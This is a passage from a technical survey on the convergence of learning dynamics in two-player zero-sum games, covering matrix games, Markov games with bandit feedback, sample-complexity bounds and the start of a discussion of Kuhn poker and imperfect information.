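| Row plays first action | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Row plays second action | 0 | 1 |

At equilibrium, the row player plays its first action 99% of the time and the column player plays its first action 49.5% of the time. From a uniform start, the column player moves towards its second action, which earns it more, and the row player responds by moving almost entirely to its first action. The column player should then return towards an even mix, but its first action is better by at most 0.01 a round, so returning takes a number of rounds proportional to $1/\delta$.

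All this time the row player's first action has been clearly better than its second, and its total lead has grown to the order of $1/\delta$. When the column player reaches its equilibrium mix, the row player should start using its second action more. But optimistic multiplicative weights ranks actions by their totals over the whole history, so it needs another $1/\delta$ rounds or so to cancel the lead. Meanwhile the column player moves well past its equilibrium mix. Cai and colleagues proved that, however small $\delta$ is, the duality gap is still above a fixed constant at some round of order $1/\delta$ or later. The policies do converge eventually in each of these games, but no single number of rounds guarantees a small duality gap in all games with two actions per player.

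Optimistic gradient descent-ascent avoids the problem. If a gradient step would push a probability above 1, the rule replaces the policy with the nearest valid one and discards the excess, so no lead builds up and the row player can change direction almost as soon as its incentive does. The duality gap of the rule's current policy shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, with a constant that depends only polynomially on the number of actions and the size of the payoffs. Multiplicative weights therefore has a worse guarantee for the policy in use, although its regret bound is better in games with many actions.

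The negative result covers optimistic follow-the-regularized-leader with several standard penalties, including one based on squared length, so using gradients is not enough if the rule keeps the full totals. Cai and colleagues proved it only for fixed step sizes. In their experiments with adaptive steps, the cycles became smaller but took longer to complete. They also connect the result to poker solvers, where regret matching plus does far better than ordinary regret matching despite similar regret bounds. Regret matching plus corresponds to a forgetful gradient rule, and ordinary regret matching to one that keeps its totals.

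With full information, other methods guarantee a duality gap of order $1/t$ for the current policy, according to Hait and colleagues. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a simple way to turn a guarantee for averages into one for current policies. Each player runs an ordinary learning rule privately and plays the running average of its outputs. The row player then observes $A\bar y_t$, the payoffs against the opponent's average, whereas its private rule needs $Ay_t$. Because payoffs are linear, it can recover them:

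$$Ay_t=t\,A\bar y_t-(t-1)\,A\bar y_{t-1} .$$

The policy in play is now the average, and neither player has to see the other's policy. This works well when policies are stored in a table, but it doesn't help with neural networks, where the original difficulty was computing the average. Multiplying by $t$ also magnifies any noise in the observed payoffs.

### Adding a penalty

Write $w=(x,y)$ for both policies and $F(w)=(-Ay,\,A^\top x)$ for the losses of their actions. In a matrix game,

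$$\langle F(w)-F(w'),\,w-w'\rangle=0$$

for every two pairs $w$ and $w'$, because the two players' terms cancel. The payoffs therefore turn the players around the equilibrium without pulling them towards it. Suppose each player also pays a penalty of strength $\tau$ on its own policy, such as $\tau/2$ times its squared length. The expression then becomes $\tau\|w-w'\|^2$, which is positive whenever the two pairs differ. A game with this property is strongly monotone. It has exactly one solution, and small enough gradient steps converge to it.

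In the $xy$ game, the penalty changes the row player's step to

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta(y_t-\tau x_t)=(1-\eta\tau)x_t+\eta y_t .$$

If $\tau=\eta$, this is the extragradient step, so in this game looking ahead is equivalent to a small penalty. The penalty doesn't pull the players away from equilibrium here because it is centred there, at $(0,0)$. If it is centred at $(1,0)$ and $\tau=0.1$, they settle about 0.1 away from equilibrium. A weaker penalty brings them closer, as does repeatedly moving the centre to the point they have reached, which divides the remaining distance by about ten each time. Solving the penalised game fully before each move of the centre is the classical proximal point method.

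The usual penalty for probabilities is based on entropy and discourages policies that concentrate on few actions. The penalised solution is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player's action probabilities are proportional to $e^{\text{payoff}/\alpha}$, where the temperature $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. In the running example, $\alpha=1$ gives first-action probabilities of about 0.489 for the row player and 0.391 for the column player, with a duality gap of about 0.195. With $\alpha=0.1$, the probabilities are about 0.409 and 0.393, and the gap is 0.032. The gap is at most $\alpha(\ln m+\ln n)$ in a game with $m$ rows and $n$ columns.

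### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, turned this idea into a learning rule called magnetic mirror descent. Let $q_t(i)$ be the expected payoff of action $i$ against the opponent's current policy. Each player updates its policy $\pi_t$ to

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\Big\{\sum_i \pi(i)q_t(i)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)\Big\} .$$

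The first term rewards actions that do well now. The last keeps the player near its current policy, and the middle term pulls it towards a fixed policy $\rho$, called the magnet. If the magnet is uniform, the middle term is the entropy penalty. The maximisation has an explicit solution:

$$\pi_{t+1}(i)\ \propto\ \big[\pi_t(i)\,\rho(i)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(i)}\big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)} .$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives multiplicative weights. With a positive temperature and a uniform magnet, the log-odds between two actions change as

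$$\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(i)}{\pi_{t+1}(j)}=\frac{1}{1+\alpha\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_t(i)}{\pi_t(j)}+\eta\big(q_t(i)-q_t(j)\big)\right] .$$

Each round's payoffs enter the log-odds once, and every later round divides their contribution by $1+\alpha\eta$. Old payoffs fade, so an action can't build up the kind of lead that delays convergence in optimistic multiplicative weights.

Let $z_\alpha$ be the penalised equilibrium and $z_t$ the players' policies in round $t$. If both players use the rule with $\eta\le\alpha/L^2$, Sokota and colleagues prove that

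$$\mathrm{KL}(z_\alpha,z_{t+1})\le\left(\frac{1}{1+\eta\alpha}\right)^t\mathrm{KL}(z_\alpha,z_1) ,$$

where the divergence adds up both players' terms and $L$ measures how sharply payoffs respond to changes in policy. In a matrix game, $L$ can be the largest absolute entry of the matrix. The bound gives a linear rate with known constants, and it holds for the current policies.

The entropy penalty has two drawbacks. First, the policies converge to the quantal response equilibrium, which remains exploitable at any fixed temperature unless it coincides with a Nash equilibrium. Second, lowering the temperature slows convergence. In the running example $L=2$, so with $\alpha=1$ the largest step the theorem allows is 0.25, and the divergence bound falls a hundredfold in 21 rounds. With $\alpha=0.1$ the largest step is 0.025, and the same reduction takes about 1,840 rounds. Guaranteeing a duality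 gap of $\varepsilon$ this way takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Combining the entropy penalty with optimistic updates improves this to about $1/\varepsilon$. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) extends this result from two players to networks of players who know the full model.

The step-size condition is stricter than necessary, but some limit is needed. In the running example with $\alpha=0.1$, step sizes above about 0.14 make the policies spiral away from the penalised equilibrium.

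Sokota and colleagues tested two ways of approaching a Nash equilibrium, one that lowers the temperature during training and one that lets the magnet trail behind the current policy. In experiments on small games with hidden information, including two simplified forms of poker, both did at least as well as counterfactual regret minimisation, though an improved version of that method, CFR+, did best. *NashDreamer* (2026), which uses magnetic mirror descent to train game-playing agents, reports no known convergence result for a changing magnet or a falling temperature. For matrix games, however, there are convergence proofs for methods closely related to the falling-temperature version, and they hold even when players see only sampled payoffs.

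### Why bandit feedback costs so much

When players see only the payoffs of the actions they take, averages can still converge at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$, but the current policies of uncoupled learners cannot. Fiegel and colleagues proved this with a game in which the row player loses 1 with these probabilities, and 0 otherwise:

| | Column plays first action | Column plays second action |
|---|---|---|
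| Row plays first action | $2/3-\varepsilon$ | $1/3+\varepsilon$ |
| Row plays second action | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

The number $\varepsilon$ is small and may be positive or negative. The column player's equilibrium policy is to mix evenly whatever $\varepsilon$ is, but the row player's is to choose the first action with probability 0.588 if $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 0.435 if $\varepsilon=-0.05$. The row player must therefore learn the sign of $\varepsilon$. But when the column player mixes evenly, both of the row player's actions lose exactly half the time for every $\varepsilon$, so the row player's losses contain no information about $\varepsilon$.

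The row player can learn only while the column player is away from equilibrium. If the column player uses its first action with probability $1/2+d$, the row player's first action loses with probability $1/2+d/3-2d\varepsilon$, and one round gives information about $\varepsilon$ proportional to $(d\varepsilon)^2$. If the duality gap shrinks as $t^{-a}$, the column player's deviation $d$ must shrink at least that fast, so the values of $d^2$ add up to at most about $T^{1-2a}$ over $T$ rounds. The row player can then detect $\varepsilon$ only if $\varepsilon$ is larger than about $T^{-(1/2-a)}$, and its own error stays at that level. This error can be as small as $T^{-a}$ only if $a$ is at most $1/4$.

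A better rate is possible if only the expected gap needs to be small. The players can explore with bad policies in a fraction $t^{-1/3}$ of rounds and use good ones in the rest, which gives an expected gap of order $t^{-1/3}$. But at round one million, such a learner still has about a 1% chance of playing a policy that is easy to exploit. If a single bad round does harm, the relevant rate is therefore $t^{-1/4}$, the best that can be guaranteed with high probability. At that rate, halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times at $t^{-1/2}$.

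### Reaching the limit

*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gave the first finite rate in this setting. It uses a bandit version of multiplicative weights with an entropy penalty whose strength falls as $t^{-1/8}$. With high probability, the current policy's gap also falls as $t^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. In 2025, Fiegel and colleagues achieved a rate of $t^{-1/4}$ with two algorithms, but one requires both players to share a random number, and the other requires the length of training to be known in advance.

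*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements. With high probability, its bound holds at every round and falls as $t^{-1/4}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The penalty strength $\tau$ falls roughly as $t^{-1/4}$ and the step size $\eta$ as $t^{-3/4}$. Each round, the penalty removes a fraction of the squared error proportional to $\eta\tau$, or about $1/t$, while sampling noise adds an amount proportional to $\eta^2$, or $t^{-3/2}$. The two balance when the squared error is of order $t^{-1/2}$, so the error is of order $t^{-1/4}$, the same as the bias from the penalty.

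This calculation requires the noise to stay bounded, which is hard to ensure. To estimate an action's loss without bias, a player divides the observed loss by the probability of choosing that action, so rare actions produce very large estimates. The new rule uses the log-barrier penalty, $-\sum_i\ln x_i$, which rises steeply as any probability approaches zero. It measures changes in policy on a scale that also depends on the probabilities, and the estimates are always bounded on that scale. With entropy they are bounded only on average. Fiegel and colleagues did not calculate the constants in their bound and expect them to be large in theory, so the result is more useful for understanding how the error scales than for deciding how long a particular run should last. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) extends the rate to games with states,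 assuming that play can reach every state reasonably quickly.

### What seeing the opponent's actions changes

The lower bound assumes that players never see each other's actions. If the row player in Fiegel and colleagues' game sees which column came up, it can estimate the four probabilities separately and learn the sign of $\varepsilon$ even while the column player mixes evenly. It is still difficult to explore while playing well in every round, as Hait and colleagues show with a three-action game in which the row player pays:

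| | First column | Second column | Third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Second row | 1 | 0 | $-\varepsilon$ |
| Third row | 0 | $\varepsilon$ | 0 |

When both players use their third action, the duality gap is only $2\varepsilon$. To measure that gap they have to learn $\varepsilon$, which they can observe only when one plays its second action and the other its third. Those two action pairs have a gap of $1+\varepsilon$, but if the players drop them early, they can't evaluate the good pair. In an ordinary one-player bandit problem, a learner can drop any action that looks bad, because it learns about the others by playing them.

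Hait and colleagues' algorithm estimates the whole payoff matrix and solves the estimated game with a log-barrier penalty, which keeps every action's probability above zero. It plays the resulting policies until the next update, and makes only about $\log t$ updates in $t$ rounds. In a game with $d$ actions per player, the current policies' gap is of order $d^2/\sqrt t$ with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors. Mixing the policy that currently looks best with uniform exploration gives an upper bound of order $t^{-1/4}$.

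Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, improves this to $\sqrt{d/t}$ and shows that no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. If all columns are identical, the column player's choices don't matter, so the game becomes a bandit problem with $d$ actions, which has a known lower bound. With ten actions per player, the new bound guarantees the same accuracy as the old one in about a thousandth as many rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm plays a weighted average of hidden learning policies and an earlier policy already known to be good. It gives less weight to hidden policies that favour rarely tried actions, because the estimates for those actions are unreliable. Each player can work out both players' policies from their shared observations, so the learners are not uncoupled in the earlier sense.

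The $t^{-1/4}$ limit applies to independent learners that see only their own payoffs. Programs that train by self-play record both players' actions, so the limit need not apply to them.

All these rates assume that both players follow the prescribed rule. If training stops, each player's final policy keeps its exploitability bound against any opponent, but a player who keeps learning may lose that bound. Cai and colleagues' 2023 rule has a property they call rationality, meaning that if the opponent's policy converges, the learner converges to a best response to it. If the opponent in the running example always plays its first column, the learner moves towards always playing its first row. An opponent who then switches to the second column wins 1 per round until the learner adapts.

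## Do the guarantees survive in games with states?

Most convergence results for matrix games assume that the payoff matrix stays the same from round to round. In a Markov game, the value of an action also depends on the state it leads to, and that state's value depends on how both players will act there. Shapley treated each state as a matrix game whose payoffs include an estimate of future payoffs. Anyone who knows the rules of the game can compute an equilibrium this way, and learners who see each other's actions can approach one from experience. There are also proofs for learners who see only their own payoffs, but these proofs require stronger assumptions, and some of their bounds on the number of steps are astronomically large.

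### One matrix game per state

In a game with no fixed length, a payoff $k$ steps from now usually counts $\gamma^k$ times its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. Let $r(s,a,b)$ be the row player's payoff when the players choose actions $a$ and $b$ in state $s$, and let $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$ be the probability that the game then moves to state $s'$. Given an estimate $w(s')$ of what each state is worth to the row player, the decision in state $s$ is a matrix game with entries

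$$M_s(w)_{ab}=r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,w(s') .$$

Shapley's operator $T$ replaces the estimate for each state with the value of that state's matrix game:

$$(Tw)(s)=\max_x\min_y\; x^\top M_s(w)\,y .$$

For example, suppose the players repeat the running example with $\gamma=0.9$, but the game ends as soon as both play their first action. There is only one state in which they choose, and its matrix is:

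| | Column plays first action | Column plays second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays first action | 2 | $-1+0.9w$ |
| Row plays second action | $-1+0.9w$ | $1+0.9w$ |

The iteration starts at $w=0$, where the value of the matrix is 0.2, as before. With $w=0.2$ the value is 0.350, and the next two rounds give 0.461 and 0.543. The values approach 0.750, where each player uses its first action with probability 0.46 instead of 0.4.

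This procedure always converges. Suppose two estimates $w$ and $w'$ differ by at most $\delta$ in every state. The entries of their matrices then differ by at most $\gamma\delta$. A row policy that secures $v$ in one matrix secures at least $v-\gamma\delta$ in the other, so the values of the two matrices also differ by at most $\gamma\delta$. Hence

$$\max_s|(Tw)(s)-(Tw')(s)|\le\gamma\,\max_s|w(s)-w'(s)| .$$

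A map with this property is a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, $w^*$, and repeated application leads there from any starting estimate.

The fixed point $w^*$ is the value of the game. If the row player uses an equilibrium policy of the matrix $M_s(w^*)$ in each state $s$, the current payoff plus the discounted value of the next state averages at least $w^*(s)$, whatever the column player does. The same is true in every later state, so the row player's expected total discounted payoff from $s$ is at least $w^*(s)$. By the same argument, the column player can keep that payoff from exceeding $w^*(s)$. The policies for the separate matrices therefore form an equilibrium of the whole game, and their security guarantee holds from every starting state, including states that equilibrium play never visits.

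Applying $T$ repeatedly is called value iteration. With $\gamma=0.99$, the proof guarantees only a 1% reduction in error per iteration, so reducing the error to a hundredth of its initial size can take 459 iterations. Each iteration has to solve a matrix game in every state (Cen, Chi and colleagues, 2022, *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games*). In a game of fixed length, a single pass backwards from the last step is enough.

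### Learning when both actions are visible

Value iteration requires the payoffs and transition probabilities. Minimax Q-learning, which Michael Littman introduced in 1994, replaces them with experience. It stores an estimate $Q(s,a,b)$ of every entry in every state's matrix. After the players choose $a$ and $b$ in state $s$, receive payoff $r$ and reach $s'$, it updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a,b)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,b)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\,\mathrm{val}\,Q(s')\big] .$$

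Here $\mathrm{val}\,Q(s')$ is the value of the estimated matrix for the next state. The term in square brackets is a noisy sample of the output of Shapley's operator, and shrinking the step size $\alpha$ over time averages out the noise. The average of that term for a given pair of actions depends on the rules of the game and the table, but not on either player's current policy. The players can therefore behave in almost any way during training, as long as they keep trying every pair of actions in every state.

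*Supplementary Materials for "Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games"* credits the convergence proof to Szepesvári and Littman (1999) and notes that the learner must see the opponent's actions, know that the game is zero-sum and solve a linear program at every step. The learner also isn't rational in the sense used above, because it aims for the equilibrium policy even against an opponent who always plays the same action.

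### Why independent learners break the argument

A learner who can't see the opponent's action can only estimate the average worth of its own actions,

$$q(s,a)=\sum_b y(b\mid s)\,Q(s,a,b) ,$$

and this average changes whenever the opponent's policy $y$ changes. In the running example, the first row is worth 0.2 when the column player uses its first column 40% of the time and 0.8 when it does so 60% of the time. The usual convergence proof for one-player Q-learning assumes that the same action in the same state always leads to the same distribution of payoffs and next states. Two independent learners violate that assumption for each other, and their estimates can diverge.

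Low-regret rules can handle a changing opponent in a matrix game, but in a game with states the matrix $M_s$ also changes whenever either player changes its behaviour in later states. Also, unlike in a matrix game, averaging policies state by state can give a different result from drawing one of them at random before each game. Suppose a player must choose the correct door twice in a row to win, and that one policy always chooses correctly and another never does. Drawing one of the two policies at random before each game wins half the time, but averaging their probabilities in each state gives a policy that wins only a quarter of the time.

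Players can cycle even when each knows the other's current policy exactly. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2020) recounts a result Anne Condon proved in 1990 for games where only one player acts in each state. The players can cycle forever if both compute a best response before every game, but play converges if only one does so while the other improves its policy step by step. Later work often uses this asymmetry by making one quantity change slowly while another adapts to it.

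### How many games does learning take?

Suppose each game lasts $H$ steps and has $S$ states, with payoffs between 0 and 1 at each step. The players have $A_1$ and $A_2$ actions, and $A$ is the larger of these numbers. They want policies from which neither can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of games they must play is as follows, with an example for 10 steps, 100 states, 10 actions each and $\varepsilon=0.1$:

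| | Number of games | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any method | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^8$ |
| Nash value iteration | $H^3SA_1A_2/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^9$ |
| V-learning | $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{10}$ |

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) give these figures in *V-Learning* and credit Liu and co-authors with the result for Nash value iteration. In this centralised method, one program sees both players' actions, builds a model of the game and solves a matrix game in each state. It adds a bonus to the estimates for rarely tried actions to encourage exploration. Because the two players' bonuses differ, the matrix games it solves are no longer exactly zero-sum. In Cai and colleagues' comparison of learning methods, the policies it plays during training have a small duality gap on average. A single policy from the run, with one set of action probabilities per state and step,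 can therefore serve as the output.

V-learning doesn't require a player to observe the opponent's actions. Each player stores an estimate of the total payoff still to come for each state and step, and runs a separate bandit algorithm for each pair to choose actions. After each move, the player adds the payoff to the estimate for the next state, uses the sum to update the current estimate, and passes the corresponding loss to the bandit algorithm. That algorithm's regret bound holds for any sequence of losses, so it still applies while the opponent is learning. Recent visits get more weight because early ones relied on poor estimates of future payoffs. On the $t$-th visit, the new observation gets weight $(H+1)/(H+t)$. For $H=10$ and $t=100$, this is 0.1, ten times its weight in a plain average.

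The bound for Nash value iteration scales with the product of the two players' action counts. The bound for V-learning scales with only the larger count but has two extra factors of $H$. V-learning therefore has the better bound only when the player with fewer actions has more than $H^2$ of them, or more than 100 in a ten-step game. Its advantage grows with more players because the number of joint actions rises exponentially.

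V-learning's output is also awkward to use. To play a game, the player draws a past training episode at random. In the first state, it draws one of the visits to that state before that episode, favouring later ones, and plays the policy it used on that visit. In the next state, it repeats the procedure, starting from the episode in which that visit took place. The random draws link its choices at different steps, so its behaviour depends on more than the current state. By Jin and colleagues' count, storing the policy takes on the order of $HSA$ numbers per training episode, or about $10^{14}$ in the example.

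A variant avoids this by never letting a value estimate rise. The estimates start too high and, with high probability, stay above the true values, so each decrease brings an estimate closer to the truth. The player can then average the policies it used in each state and output ordinary action probabilities, which need only about 10,000 numbers in the example. Neither version comes with a guarantee about the policy in use at a given moment of training.

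### Making one player slow

Policy gradient methods, which many practical systems use, adjust a policy in the direction that appears to raise its expected payoff. Daskalakis and colleagues studied two players who each do this using only their own actions and payoffs. Each player occasionally acts at random to explore, and after each game it raises the probability of the actions it took in proportion to the total payoff. With equal step sizes, the players can cycle, as they do in matrix games.

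They solve this by giving the players very different step sizes, proportional to $\varepsilon^{10.5}$ and $\varepsilon^6$ for a target error of $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, one player's steps are about 32,000 times as large as the other's, ignoring constants. The fast player stays close to a best response, so the slow player in effect learns against its worst-case opponent. Against a fixed opponent, a policy that no small change can improve is already a best response, even though the payoff isn't a concave function of the policy, provided the starting states cover the game adequately.

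The number of games needed is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, the size of the game and a measure of how hard some states are to reach. The guarantee covers only the slow player, and only on average over training, so a policy drawn at random from that player's training history has expected exploitability of at most $\varepsilon$. The other player's policy requires a second run with the roles reversed. The players must also agree beforehand which one will be slow, and real opponents have no reason to do so.

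Extragradient, which looks one step ahead, might remove the need for unequal steps, but the usual proof that it converges doesn't cover games with states. That proof requires that the players' combined gradient step never point away from the equilibrium, which is true in matrix games. Daskalakis and colleagues show that this condition can fail in the ratio game, which has one state and in which the chosen actions determine both the payoff and the probability of stopping. The version of the running example that ends when both players use their first action is a ratio game. Extragradient still converged in Daskalakis and colleagues' experiments, even in a random game where the condition failed arbitrarily close to equilibrium, but they left a proof of convergence as an open problem.

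### Making the value estimates slow

Both players can use the same learning rule and still converge if each updates its policy quickly and its estimates of future value slowly. The payoff matrix in each state then stays almost fixed while the players learn to play it, much like an ordinary matrix game. The value estimates slowly follow Shapley's operator, which is a contraction, so they converge to the correct values.

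*Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves that this works with very little information. Each player sees the state and its own payoffs, and doesn't need to know that it has an opponent. The player estimates the value $q(s,a)$ of each action in each state, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{q(s,a)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a temperature. After each action, it divides the step size by that action's probability, so that estimates for rare actions keep up with the rest. It also keeps an estimate of each state's value, which it moves more slowly towards the average of the action values.

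The result depends on how easily play moves between states. If the players can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions, and the temperature settles at a small positive number, the error in the value estimates ends up at most proportional to that temperature. If every state remains reachable whatever the players do, the temperature can fall to zero and the estimates converge to the true values. Weighted averages of the players' policies converge too. However, the result gives no convergence rate, and Cai and colleagues note that the current policies may still cycle.

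The lack of a convergence rate matters in practice. In one of Sayin and colleagues' simulations, with five states and three actions per player, the temperature starts at 0.07 and, under the formula they used, is still about 0.066 after a million visits to a state. Halving it would take about $10^{98}$ visits. The estimates settled close to the equilibrium values, but this is better evidence about learning with a small, almost constant temperature than about the limit in the theorem.

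Cen and colleagues obtained a rate for the current policies by assuming much more information. In their method, both players know the game and use optimistic multiplicative weights with an entropy penalty, while the value estimates change slowly. The policies converge at a linear rate to the penalised equilibrium. With a weak enough penalty, they reach a duality gap of $\varepsilon$ within about

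$$\frac{S}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon}$$

iterations, ignoring logarithms. With 100 states, $\gamma=0.99$ and payoffs between 0 and 1 per step, total payoffs can reach 100, and the bound for a gap of 1 is $10^{12}$ iterations. Cen and colleagues' own comparison gives about $10^6$ for methods that run a matrix-game solver inside value iteration. Their method is simpler to implement because it has no inner solver, but it has the weaker bound.

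The value update also requires each player to know the entropy of the opponent's policy, which an independent learner can't observe. Ma's extension to networks of more than two players is also limited to games of fixed length, because finding even approximate equilibria with policies that don't change over time is PPAD-hard in the discounted version.

### Rates when players see only their own payoffs

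In 2023, Cai and colleagues removed the exchange of entropies and proved a rate for current policies under bandit feedback. Zhang compares it with two other results, by Wei and co-authors (2021) and Chen and co-authors (2024), and with a faster algorithm in a preprint of October 2026. All the rates below ignore logarithms and the size of the game:

| Work | Policies covered | Duality gap after $t$ steps | Factor in steps needed to halve the gap |
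|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and co-authors (2021) | Final policy, with high probability | $t^{-1/8}$ | 256 |
| Chen and co-authors (2024) | Final policy, in expectation | $t^{-1/8}$ | 256 |
| Cai and colleagues (2023) | Every step, with high probability | $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ for any $\nu>0$ | Just over 512 |
| Zhang (2026) | Every step, with high probability | $t^{-1/4}$ | 16 |

The two results for final policies appear faster than Cai and colleagues' result, but they guarantee less. Wei and co-authors' players must hold their policies fixed for several steps while they estimate gradients, then update together. They also need to know in advance how long it can take to reach a state. Cai and colleagues' players don't need this coordination or knowledge. However, Cai and colleagues' bound contains the factor $L^{2+1/\nu}$, where $L$ bounds the expected time to reach any state. Lowering $\nu$ from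 1 to 0.1 improves the rate from $t^{-1/10}$ to nearly $t^{-1/9}$ but raises this factor from $L^3$ to $L^{12}$.

Wei and co-authors, Cai and colleagues, and Zhang all assume that such an $L$ exists for every pair of policies, so even if both players try to avoid a state, they must reach it within $L$ steps on average. Chen and co-authors use a related condition. Assuming that $L$ exists is strong because it fails in any game with an irreversible move, such as a capture in chess, unless the game restarts and every position is still unavoidable. Without this assumption, a player may have almost no experience in a state that an opponent could later steer it into.

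Cai and colleagues also prove a result without the assumption, but for a weaker notion called path convergence. It measures how far each player's choice in the current state is from equilibrium, assuming that both will play perfectly afterwards. This error, averaged over the states visited, falls as $t^{-1/10}$, so both players act close to equilibrium in all but a vanishing fraction of steps. The result doesn't limit the exploitability of the current policy, because a best-responding opponent may head for states that the learners rarely visited.

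### How Zhang's algorithm works

The value estimates define each state's matrix. If they change often, a rarely visited state's matrix may change many times between two visits, so its policy never catches up. Zhang's algorithm keeps the value estimates fixed during stretches of play that each last until the players have visited every state at least once. At each visit to a state, the players update their policies for that state using the same log-barrier penalty as in matrix games. They also update a separate, faster average of the observed payoffs plus estimated future values.

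At the end of a stretch, each value estimate moves towards this faster average by a small, capped amount. The penalty strength $\tau$ then falls, more slowly if the estimate and the average still differ. Both players see the same states, and because one player's gain is the other's loss, they can work out the same payoffs. They therefore compute identical value estimates without communicating.

The duality gap is roughly proportional to $\tau$. Late in training, each stretch reduces $\tau$ by a fraction proportional to at most $\tau^4$, so reaching a given $\tau$ takes on the order of $\tau^{-4}$ stretches. Each stretch lasts on the order of $L+1$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. The gap after $t$ steps is therefore of order $t^{-1/4}$, the same exponent as in matrix games. Zhang also proves that the algorithm is rational. The paper is recent, and Zhang reports using the language model GPT-6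 Astra to help with calculations in the proofs and to check them.

### What the rate means in steps

With $A$ and $B$ actions for the two players and payoffs between 0 and 1 per step, Zhang's bound is

$$\frac{(A+B)\,(L+1)^{1/4}}{(1-\gamma)^{9/4}\,(t+1)^{1/4}} ,$$

up to constants and logarithms. Take two actions each, $\gamma=0.99$ and $L=99$. For comparison, a game with 100 states has this $L$ if the next state is always a uniformly random choice among the other 99. The bound becomes

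$$\frac{4\times3.162\times31{,}623}{(t+1)^{1/4}}\approx\frac{400{,}000}{(t+1)^{1/4}} .$$

Total payoffs range up to 100, so a gap of 1 is 1% of the range. The bound falls below 1 after about $400{,}000^4\approx2.6\times10^{22}$ steps, which would take a simulator running a billion steps per second about 800,000 years. For roughly the first $2.6\times10^{14}$ steps, the bound is uninformative because it is above 100, the largest possible gap.

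Most of this comes from the discount factor. Zhang scales the value estimates to lie between 0 and 1 and shows that the duality gap is at most $2/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the sum of two errors: how far the policies are from equilibrium in the separate matrix games, and how far the value estimates are from satisfying Shapley's equation. With $\gamma=0.99$ the multiplier is 20,000, so this bound guarantees a gap of 1 only if the total error is below 0.00005. With $\gamma=0.9$ and the same $L$, total payoffs range up to 10, and guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 (1% of that range) takes about $2.6\times10^{17}$ steps, a hundred-thousandth as many.

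These figures are worst-case upper bounds, not forecasts of training time. They cover every game with the given discount factor, number of actions and hitting time, and they leave out constants that could make them larger. A particular game may need far fewer steps, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy is safe at that point. Checking that would require computing a best response and measuring the exploitability directly.

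## What changes when players cannot see the whole state?

Shapley's method relies on both players seeing the current state. Each state then has a single value, and a player can act well there without knowing what happened earlier. In poker, players cannot see each other's cards, so a bet may come from a strong hand or a bluff. The right response depends on how often the opponent bluffs, which is part of the opponent's policy earlier in the game.

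### Kuhn poker as a game tree

In 1950 Harold Kuhn published a three-card version of poker that is small enough to analyse by hand. The deck holds a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player pays 1 into the pot and receives one card. The first player either checks or bets 1. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player checks or bets 1, and if there is a bet, the first player folds or calls. A player who folds loses 1. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins 1 if there was no bet and 2 if there was.

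An extensive-form game represents these rules as a tree that branches at the deal and at every decision, with a payoff at the end of each branch. A history is the path from the start of the tree to a point in it. An information set groups the histories that the player to move can't tell apart. If the second player holds the Queen and faces a bet, its information set contains two histories, because the first player could have the Jack or the King. A policy gives action probabilities for each information set, so the probabilities are the same in both histories. Each player in Kuhn poker has six information sets, two for each card.

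The theory usually assumes perfect recall, which means that players never forget what they did or observed. All histories in an information set then contain the same earlier actions by the player to move, so that player's beliefs about the hidden cards depend only on chance and the opponent's policy. Kuhn proved that a player with perfect recall can do as well by randomising separately at each information set as by drawing a complete plan at random before the game.

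### Why positions can't be solved one at a time

In Kuhn poker, the value of a Queen facing a bet depends on how often the first player bluffs. Folding always loses 1. Calling loses 2 if the first player bets only with the King, but breaks even on average if the first player always bets with both the Jack and the King. In any equilibrium where the first player bets at all, it bets with the Jack a third as often as with the King, so a quarter of the bets against a Queen are bluffs. Calling then loses 1 on average, the same as folding. The first player's best bluffing rate depends in turn on how often the second player calls, so the two decisions must be solved together.

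A good policy can depend on branches of the game that were never reached. Brown and Sandholm (2017) show this in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* with a game called Coin Toss. The first player sees how a fair coin landed and either sells the coin or plays. Selling earns 0.50 on average if the coin landed heads and loses 0.50 on average if it landed tails. If the first player plays, the second player guesses how the coin landed without seeing it. The first player loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong.

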